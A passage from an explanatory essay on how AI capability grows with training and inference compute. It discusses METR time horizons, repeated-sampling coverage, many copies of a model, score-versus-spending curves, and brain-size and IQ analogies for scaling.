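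Differences in error rate between tasks would also produce a ratio like the one METR found. If the error rate per step is 1% on half of all tasks and 0.1% on the other half, the 50% horizon is about 180 steps and the 80% horizon is about 44, a ratio of 4.1.

Models can also recover from mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts, they attributed 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures to repeating actions that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. A model that learns to catch and repair half of its errors doubles its horizon without making fewer errors. But Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when the text they are working from contains their own earlier mistakes, which makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts.

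### Growth per year and growth per unit of compute

Parker Whitfill and colleagues found in 2025 that training compute and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year. Better algorithms, better data and reinforcement learning also lengthened horizons in those years, so dividing one trend by the other overstates the effect of compute and doesn't show that the horizon is proportional to it.

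The table shows the result of this division for each of METR's three doubling times, using Epoch's growth rates of fourfold a year for training compute and twelvefold a year for effective compute.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in horizon per year | Exponent, training compute | Exponent, effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 0.88 | 0.49 |
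| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17-fold | 2.05 | 1.14 |

In some periods the horizon seems to grow more slowly than training compute, and in others as its square. Comparing pairs of models gives an even wider range of growth rates. GPT-4 took about 5,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and its horizon was about 160 times as long, so the horizon grew as compute to the power of 0.6. Opus 4.6 had a horizon about 200 times as long as GPT-4's. If it was among the many Claude models that took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, it needed at most five times GPT-4's compute, and the exponent is above 3. No single law relating horizon to training compute could produce both exponents.

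The data are also uncertain. Companies seldom publish the compute behind their recent models, so outsiders have to estimate it. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so METR tested the closest substitutes it could find.

A better estimate comes from models trained the same way with different amounts of compute. Within Meta's Llama families, each tenfold increase in compute added about 9 points to the Epoch index. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR had tested. Together, these figures imply that ten times the compute makes the horizon about 3.5 times as long, so the horizon grows as compute to the power of 0.54. This exponent ranges from roughly 0.4 to 0.7 across the Llama families. The calculation is rough because it combines relationships from two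 different sets of models.

With that exponent, fourfold annual growth in compute would double the horizon about every 11 months. The horizon has actually doubled in well under 11 months, so other improvements must have contributed much of the growth. Those improvements can also speed up when growth in compute doesn't, as METR's review of Anthropic found.

Anyone who extends the yearly trend therefore assumes that compute, algorithms and everything else will keep improving at their recent rates. If the supply of chips stopped growing, horizons might lengthen much more slowly, even if each tenfold increase in compute still had the same effect.

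### Hours or doublings?

The time horizon has a true zero, so it is a ratio scale for task length, but not necessarily for ability. Some critics argue that the logarithm of the horizon is a fairer scale, because the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty. The time a task takes also depends on what the person already knows. An adult can recall in a second the answer to a multiplication that a young child must work out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an hour.

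In the simplest version of this idea, the time a person needs for a task is proportional to 10^(difficulty − ability), where ability is the person's. Each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time by the same factor, and each equal step in ability divides it by that factor. Because human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model's horizon will grow exponentially even if the model improves at a steady rate in the difficulty of the tasks it masters.

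Research on human test-takers and METR's own data both give this some support. Among test-takers, differences in ability tend to multiply or divide response times. In METR's data, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as its maintainers did. Few people would call the maintainers 18 times as capable, and much of the gap came from their familiarity with the code.

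Counting ability in hours also leads to strange comparisons. METR's corrected figures are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. The 426-minute difference exceeds Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so by that measure one version step would be a greater advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the step is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 measurement was noisy and above the trend, but a smoother series has the same problem, because each doubling adds as many hours as all the earlier ones combined.

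Employers do pay for labour by the hour, which is a reason to care about hours. Even so, a model with twice the horizon need not be twice as useful. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), explains that if a model needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out. (METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement for the same cost.)

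Using the logarithmic scale also requires assuming that every doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty. A task can take two hours because it has many routine steps or because it has one step that is hard to think of, and METR's tasks involve both. The step-error formula suits routine work, because a model that makes fewer errors can complete longer tasks. When the difficulty lies in one hard step, the argument about difficulty applies better, because the model either has the idea it needs or lacks it.

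The logarithm of task length seems a better scale for comparing models' abilities, while task length in hours is more useful for asking what work they could take on. If the exponent of 0.54 is about right, each tenfold increase in compute doubles task length about 1.8 times, so ability on the logarithmic scale grows logarithmically with compute.

The result also depends on whom METR timed. If every contractor had been twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long and the doubling time would stay the same. But if METR tended to give the harder tasks to stronger people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

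### From test tasks to real work

Kwa considers the long-run slope the most important result and has repeatedly warned against reading too much into individual horizons. Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, better-paid jobs presumably take longer, but OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, and Kwa does not know why.

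High reliability is also hard to measure. Some work is worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, but measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty. Long tasks are difficult too, and METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but the tasks Kwa describes involve no exchanges with a human, so Kwa thinks it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean.

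In its November update, METR tried tasks that call for more judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers can't easily check such work, which may slow progress on it.

Companies have begun to publish results from their own research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By type of work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models.

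The essay on Naam's website puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than METR-based estimates. Part of the gap probably comes from measuring task length by different people's working times. If company researchers are 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's contractors, as METR's own maintainers were, the remaining gap at OpenAI would be about two- to sevenfold, which is still a large difference between tidy test tasks and real ones.

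OpenAI's figures also suggest that the rate of growth depends on the reliability required. Fitting METR's formula to the two bands of task length gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, though these figures may be well off because they extrapolate to tasks much shorter than those in either band. In METR's original data, the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate. If the 80% horizon is now growing more slowly, a forecast based on the 50% trend will be too optimistic about work that has to be right most of the time.

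## Do longer thinking and more copies follow the same curve as more training?

Kwa and colleagues gave each model enough tokens for its success rate to level off before they calculated its time horizon. That has become harder because recent models keep improving at token budgets far above the usual ones. How capable a model appears now depends on its inference compute, which can be used for one longer attempt at a task, many separate attempts at the same task, or many copies of the model working on different tasks. A longer attempt often raises benchmark scores roughly logarithmically until they level off, whereas extra copies can raise total output in proportion to compute.

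### One longer attempt

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how well models perform when they work longer on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The five main benchmarks cover command-line tasks (TerminalBench), software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro), expert mathematics (FrontierMath), medicine (HealthBench) and expert knowledge in many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam). The study also uses earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models.

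Each model did five runs of every task under each of two conditions. In one, it learned after each submission whether its answer was right, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. A run could last for 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks and include up to 999 submissions.

The table gives the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual budget to the largest one tested. The last column shows that gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

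| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

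TerminalBench gained 1.3 points from a budget increase of only 37%, which makes its curve almost as steep as FrontierMath's. SWE-Bench Pro's curve, however, had flattened by this stage. Most of its gains come at smaller budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable, because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

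McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as levelling off if it rose by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. By that rule, all six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens, but all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. On short cybersecurity puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

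Performance can plateau even when more compute could still help. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended with tokens left because the researchers' software stopped models that kept submitting equivalent answers. A different set-up might have produced better results. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

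Newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving the tasks within their reach more consistently. They also used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks in this analysis, but this change was less regular. Like other efficiency gains, using fewer tokens only shifts the curve. Forethought argued in January 2025 that a higher plateau or a steeper slope would be more impressive, and newer models have raised the plateau on several benchmarks.

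Evidence on the slope is mixed. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found no consistent change in slope across half-year periods, although scores rose and models could usually use more tokens before levelling off. AISI's method suits the question better because it follows each model as its token budget grows. Ruiloba Portilla compared the best models at each level of token use, so different points on a curve can come from different models.

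### Longer tasks or more effort?

Measured by task length, the returns to longer attempts look better. AISI looked for the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. The number rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. (AISI's round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one suggest a steeper rise.)

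A low budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, one recent model's 80% time horizon went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Twenty times the tokens made the horizon six times as long, so it grew as compute to the power of about 0.6. That is close to the exponent of 0.54 estimated above for training compute. The match may be a coincidence, since the figures come from different models and kinds of task. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

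People disagree about whether reasoning models' progress can last. Ord divided their gains into those from better training and those from longer thinking. Longer thinking accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 92% on a mock mathematics competition. If most progress comes from longer thinking, the cost of each answer keeps rising, and eventually it is cheaper to hire a person.

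Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that people also charge more for larger jobs. If a model uses ten times the tokens on a task ten times as long, its cost relative to a person's stays the same. Redwood expects compute to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, after which each further gain takes ever more compute. Past that point, it suggests that eight times the compute might double the horizon in fields where answers are easy to check, which is an exponent of a third.

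The two arguments are partly about different cases. Ord's percentages are for fixed questions, where longer thinking does raise the model's cost relative to a person's. OpenAI's o3 was an extreme example in late 2024. Its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person could solve for $3, according to Forethought. Redwood's point applies when the tasks get longer. AISI's token counts give it some support, but Redwood's own charts use invented data.

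Longer thinking can also replace some training. Ruiloba Portilla found that the best models trained with around 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score on GPQA Diamond that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla reports 1.4. The factor is close to the fifteenfold reduction in search that Jones found in Hex. The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in tokens, because under the common training recipe, a model with ten times the training compute uses about 3.2 times the compute per token. The less trained models here would therefore need 4.5 times the inference compute.

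### Many attempts at one task

Instead of thinking for longer, a model can start again. In the simplest case, each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 9.6% of the time, almost ten times as often as a single attempt. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) shows that the chance of success in k attempts can never exceed kp, so it grows nearly in proportion to k at first and then slows. With a hundred attempts the chance is 63%, and with a thousand it is almost 100%. The same model's success rate on the same task therefore grows roughly linearly and then levels off, like the upper part of an S-curve, as compute increases a thousandfold.

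In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on whole benchmarks, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. One small model's coverage of a set of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

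Coverage often rose almost in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts. A more accurate description, for most models and tasks, was

coverage ≈ e^(a·k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. This has the same form as the accuracy curve that Fogelson and colleagues derived from the scaling law for training compute, with attempts in place of operations. In both cases, minus the logarithm of the success rate falls as a power law.

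The match is surprising, because the failure rate on any one problem should fall exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential fall on individual mathematics problems and explained why the average over a benchmark falls more slowly. Benchmarks contain problems of very different difficulty. The model solves the easier ones within a few attempts, and progress then depends on a shrinking group of problems that it almost never solves in any one attempt.

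The table compares a single problem with a benchmark on which the chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The average failure rate on that benchmark is 1/(k + 1).

| Attempts | Failure rate, one problem with p = 1% | Failure rate, whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | 37% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 practically eliminates failure on the single problem but only cuts the benchmark's failure rate to a tenth. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if the number of very hard problems also follows a power law. The curve's shape therefore depends partly on which problems people put in the benchmark.

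This also limits forecasts. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that a fixed number of attempts per problem generally cannot determine the success rate for a larger number, even with unlimited problems of the same kind. For example, a problem that a model fails 16 times might have a success rate of 1% or zero. Using Brown and colleagues' data, they calculated the range of failure rates after 1,000 attempts that would be consistent with the results from 16. The highest possible rate was 1.5 times the lowest in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty shrank to about 3% on the two sets of mathematics results. A fitted curve may still predict well, but that depends on an assumption about the hardest problems.

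### Finding the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but someone still has to identify the correct attempt. On a set of mathematics problems, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. When Brown and colleagues chose one answer without knowing the solution, by majority vote or with a model trained to rate answers, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

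Taking a vote over more attempts doesn't help when a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If the model gives the right answer in 1% of attempts and a particular wrong answer in 5%, adding votes only makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A perfect checker that tested each attempt would find the right answer after 100 attempts on average.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied checkers that sometimes make mistakes, such as software tests that miss a bug. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are right and pass the tests, and another 2% are wrong but pass anyway. If the model keeps trying until an attempt passes, that attempt will be right only a third of the time, however much compute is available. They found that weaker models produced more of these false passes, and that the best number of attempts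 was often below ten once they counted the harm done by wrong answers.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. Ten short runs gave higher coverage on average on all five main benchmarks, but the gain was 28 percentage points on HealthBench and only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did better with one long run. Splitting the budget helps only when each run is long enough to make progress, and newer models seem to benefit more from longer runs. Coverage counts a success if any of the ten runs succeeds, so achieving these gains in practice would require a checker that always identifies a successful run.

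Coverage is the right measure when one success is enough. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians checked the proof, so the model doesn't need to find it again. But a hospital that needs an answer today cares about the answer it will receive.

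### Many copies on different tasks

The strongest case for linear growth is many copies working on separate tasks. If one copy translates 100 documents a day, a thousand copies with enough documents translate 100,000, so each added unit of compute brings the same number of translations. Because the count has a true zero and equal steps, we don't need a theory of intelligence to say that output has doubled. In this sense, Altman's ten gigawatts might do twice the work of five.

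Adding copies of a model doesn't let the system translate harder documents. If the model fails on legal contracts, a thousand copies of it will fail on them too. Running each copy faster has a similar effect, which is why Hutter found it hard to say whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one. Intelligence therefore grows linearly with this extra compute if it means output, but doesn't grow if it means the difficulty of the tasks the system can do.

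With a fixed supply of compute, longer thinking and more copies compete. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if performance relies on more inference compute, developers can run fewer copies of each model at once. In AISI's cybersecurity figures, the model can handle 40-minute tasks with 2.5 million tokens per run and four-hour tasks with 50 million. A supply of 2.5 billion tokens therefore allows either 1,000 short runs, covering about 670 hours of human work, or 50 long runs, covering 200 hours. The longer runs do less work in total, but they can complete tasks that the shorter runs would usually fail.

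Output also stops growing in proportion to the number of copies when the tasks depend on one another. Suppose a project takes one copy 100 days, of which 90 can be divided among any number of copies and 10 must happen in order. Ten copies finish in 19 days. A thousand copies need just over 10 days, and no number of copies can finish in less than 10.

Copies that work together also have to coordinate. Ten copies have 45 possible pairs and 100 have 4,950, so if each copy had to keep up with every other, communication would grow with the square of their number. Managers and shared records can reduce the communication needed, as they do in companies. Copies of one model may also waste effort by having the same ideas.

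Some work needs resources that extra copies of a model don't supply. An AI company may have to spend millions of dollars on training compute to find out whether a new method works in its largest models. If it can afford ten such tests a year, it can still run only ten after doubling the number of copies that suggest methods. The extra copies may lead to better suggestions, but the improvement may not be proportional to the number of copies.

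### Ability as a curve of score against spending

In a July 2026 METR survey of metrics, the economist Tom Cunningham describes an agent by a curve that gives its score for each amount of money, tokens or time it uses. A benchmark score is only one point on this curve. Other metrics give the score at which the curve flattens, the amount needed to reach a set score, or the slope.

Two invented agents show how much the choice matters. The older one scores 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the dollars spent, and the newer one scores 20 times that logarithm. With $10 each, they score 10 and 20. With $1,000 each, they score 30 and 60, so the gap triples. To score 30, the older agent needs $1,000 and the newer one $32. The newer agent is therefore 10 points better, 30 points better or 31 times cheaper, depending on the comparison.

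Cunningham treats logarithmic growth and power laws as common patterns that vary by field, and allows that some tasks may follow neither. The survey also compares people with agents on the same graph. Cunningham thinks that on most current tasks, an agent's curve rises quickly and then flattens, while a person's keeps rising for longer. The curves cross at METR's expenditure horizon.

METR (2026) tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction loss as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR concluded from interviews and an AI model's estimates of the work involved that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human labour, or very roughly $2,500.

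The cost of each 1% gain stayed at about $2,500 while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so people's percentage gains grew linearly with spending. Speed grew exponentially with spending, because at that cost every further $170,000 or so halves the training time. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range.

Six AI agents then worked on the problem alone, with up to $10,000 each for tokens and experiments. METR re-ran their solutions so that lucky timings wouldn't count as gains. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 didn't make training any faster. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. The newer agents' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending.

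Two agents may not beat a person with a budget of $2,000, even if one agent beats a person with $1,000. To explain why, METR compares improvements to apples on a tree. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, leaving none within reach of a second copy. On a different tree, the second copy would do as well as the first. Adding copies can therefore bring proportional returns when they work on separate problems, but sharply diminishing returns when they all work on the same one.

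Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 processors, which they probably used inefficiently. METR thinks cheaper experiments would not have changed the horizons much, since the curves had already flattened. The assumed cost of human work matters far more. Raising the assumed human cost of each 1% from $1,000 to $10,000 increases Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, from $120 to $14,400.

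These agents are no longer the best available. As The Decoder noted, METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and newer models have followed. The trial also left out people working with AI, who might do better than either alone. If agents come to outperform people at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined. METR suggests then measuring agents by their cost for each 1% gain, as it already does for people.

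## What do brains and IQ scores suggest?

Extra copies of a model do more work but can't solve harder problems. Larger brains may help with harder problems, since species with larger brains tend to do better on some problem-solving tests, and people with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. This evidence links brain size to ability but doesn't establish how ability grows with size, because brains that differ in size also differ in many other ways. A 2026 post on the LessWrong forum nevertheless gives an estimate of about 50 IQ points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. Other methods mostly give lower figures, and the IQ scale has little meaning far above the human range.

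### Brain size and test scores

*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies that had scanned people's brains and tested their intelligence. Across more than 26,000 participants, the correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24. Many other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave correlations between 0.10 and 0.37. The first study to use magnetic resonance scans had reported 0.51, but most later ones found much weaker correlations.

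A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so people whose brain volume is one standard deviation above the mean score about 3.6 points higher on average. Suppose one standard deviation of brain volume is 10% of the mean. If IQ grows with the logarithm of volume, a brain ten times as large would add 87 points. If IQ grows linearly, the same brain would add 324 points. The two curves are almost identical over a difference of 10%, so we can't tell from data on people which is right.

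Both calculations also assume that the extra volume causes the higher scores. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could affect both brain volume and scores. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, cites a study that found no significant correlation between brain size and general ability within families. Men also have larger brains than women on average, with little or no difference in mean intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that differences in the brain's structure and connections compensate for size.

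### Neurons and abilities across species

Comparing species gives a much wider range of brain sizes, but volume is a poor guide to the number of neurons. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 11 times as large, while a rodent brain with ten times as many is 35 times as large, because rodents with more neurons also have larger ones. Herculano-Houzel's group established this by breaking brain tissue down into a uniform mixture and counting the cells.

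| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 8 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

The capybara's brain is heavier than the capuchin's but has less than half as many neurons. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives the whole-brain figures for apes and elephants, and *The elephant brain in numbers* gives their cortical figures. Almost all of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees in the whole brain, but only twice as many in the cortex.

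Ability is harder to measure. In *The Evolution of Self-Control*, MacLean, Hare and colleagues gave two tests to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, the animal had to get food from a transparent cylinder by reaching round to the open end, without first grabbing at it through the wall. In the other, it saw food moved from a familiar hiding place to a new one and had to search in the new place. Among primates, the logarithm of brain volume accounted for 55% to 68% of the variation in scores between species.

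That result doesn't show that a logarithm fits better than another curve, because MacLean and colleagues took the logarithm of brain volume before fitting a straight line. The scores were also percentages, which have to level off eventually. When they considered brain size together with the variety of foods a species eats, diet accounted for about twice as much of the variation as brain size did.

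A broader set of tests showed much smaller differences. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave 13 macaques and 5 baboons 16 tasks that other researchers had given to great apes and human toddlers. The monkeys did about as well as the apes, although macaques and baboons have only 1 to 3 billion cortical neurons. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial understanding and tool use. Toddlers had done about as well as apes on physical tasks but better on social ones. Schmitt and colleagues warn that the tasks' designers were looking for specifically human skills, so the tests may miss differences between other species.

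Herculano-Houzel expects ability to rise exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combinations. The number of neurons roughly triples from baboon to gorilla and again from gorilla to human, but by this reasoning returns increase, so the second step could bring a much larger gain in ability. The idea is untested because, as Herculano-Houzel accepts, the gains are difficult to quantify.

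### A brain four times as large

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to challenge the idea that each equal gain in intelligence needs exponentially more computing power. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzees' brains. He thinks most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms in the brain. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough, our ancestors would probably have become human much sooner. But even with those algorithms, human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times as large as a chimpanzee's.

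He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and additional thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy. Our ancestors' brains instead grew as their algorithms improved, so the benefit of additional brain tissue must have continued to outweigh the energy it used.

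This is good evidence against very sharply diminishing returns over that range. But it measures returns in surviving offspring, and a small gain in ability might make a large difference to survival. Yudkowsky himself says we can learn very little from the record about what a larger brain would do with the same algorithms.

The human brain looks more like an enlarged ape brain than Yudkowsky suggests. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the human cortex gained roughly 8 billion neurons while keeping the same layers and similar proportions of cell types as in other great apes. The extra neurons seem to have formed more modules and specialised areas. However, two brains with the same kinds of cells can still be wired differently.

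Culture and language changed too. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models how learning from others could have driven the growth of the brain. A larger brain is more useful when there is more knowledge to acquire, and a species with larger brains can pass on more knowledge. An engineer who designs a bridge relies on methods that other people took centuries to develop, and the size of the engineer's brain doesn't reflect the thinking that went into those methods. The toddlers' results fit this explanation, because the toddlers matched apes on physical tasks but were already better at social ones, which draw on skills that help people learn from each other.

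Yudkowsky considers it an open problem how much credit goes to individual intelligence and how much to accumulated knowledge. His argument therefore weakens the claim that large gains always need exponentially more hardware, but it doesn't show that hardware alone produces large gains.

### The same software on more hardware

AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* considers how more hardware would affect a general AI running roughly the same algorithms, a comparison that evolution can't provide. It concludes that nobody knows, but lists comparisons between people and between species as promising evidence. AI Impacts had not reviewed that research when it wrote the page.

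The answer could affect when AI becomes competitive with people. If performance rises faster than hardware, a machine that costs as much as a thousand people might match their output before a machine that costs as much as one person can match that person's. Developers could then reach human-level efficiency sooner by building very large systems.

AI Impacts also gives a hypothetical example in which each doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points, or about 66 points per tenfold increase, so IQ grows logarithmically with hardware. But if 20 points above the smartest human were enough to solve problems that thousands of scientists could not, scientific discoveries would increase far faster than hardware. The example is not based on data. It is meant to show that a gain in IQ can have very different practical consequences depending on what it allows someone to do.

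### How IQ scales are built

Early intelligence tests compared a child's "mental age" with their actual age. Modern IQ scores usually depend on rank. The publisher gives the test to a large sample of people, ranks their results and assigns scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Doing better than 84% of people gives a score of 115, better than 97.7% gives 130, and better than 99.87% gives 145.

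The step from an IQ of 100 to 115 equals the step from 115 to 130 by convention. If people with IQs of 100, 115 and 130 solve 20, 40 and 80 puzzles an hour, IQ grows with the logarithm of puzzle-solving speed. If they solve 20, 30 and 40, IQ grows linearly with speed. We can't use the bell curve to decide which pattern is more natural, because the test's publisher scales the scores to produce that curve.

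The same problem arises when testing theories about the causes of intelligence. If many small genetic and environmental effects add up, ability should roughly follow a bell curve. If they multiply, the *logarithm* of ability should follow one, and a few people should be far ahead of everyone else. Converting measurements of ability to IQ scores would hide this difference.

Some tests instead use item response theory, with the same kind of logistic curve as Epoch's index. According to the LessWrong post, scores from this method rise almost linearly with rank-based IQs between about 70 and 145. This is some reason to treat IQ as an interval scale within that range, if one accepts the logistic assumption. Too few people score above the range to check whether the relationship continues.

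### Fifty points for each tenfold increase

According to the post, the chance of correctly answering a single question on a human test usually rises from 10% to 90% over a range of 25 to 70 IQ points, or about 50 on average. AI benchmark scores follow a similar curve over time. Models typically go from 10% to 90% in 6 to 24 months, and the post uses one year as the average.

The author then estimates that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so a typical benchmark takes a tenfold increase to saturate. Matching the widths of the two curves suggests that this increase corresponds to roughly 50 IQ points, though the author calls the estimate rough and gives a range of 25 to 100.

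At the central estimate of 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in compute, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 takes 18 orders of magnitude more compute (900/50). Doubling compute every two years would add only about 7 IQ points a year. The author concludes that AI is unlikely to reach an IQ near 1,000 soon if present trends continue and AI doesn't speed up its own development.

One weakness of this comparison is that the human width is for a single question, while the benchmark width covers many questions of varying difficulty. Suppose each question takes half an order of magnitude to go from 10% to 90%, but the benchmark as a whole takes a full order of magnitude because some questions are harder than others. Comparing single questions in both cases would then give 100 IQ points per order of magnitude instead of 50.

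The width of a question's curve also depends on how well the question measures general ability. A question about an obscure word has a wide curve among people, because whether they know the word depends on what they happen to have read. Language models are all trained on huge amounts of text, so their curve for the same question might be much narrower. That difference would come from how people and models learn words, and would not show how much intelligence ten times more compute adds.

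Another objection to the exchange rate is that people design benchmarks to suit current models. The author replies that the curves are most regular on a logarithmic axis, which supports the choice of axis but not the figure of 50. Suppose effective compute grew a hundredfold a year and designers still made benchmarks that lasted one year. Each benchmark would then span two orders of magnitude, and the same calculation would give 25 IQ points per order of magnitude.

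### Other estimates

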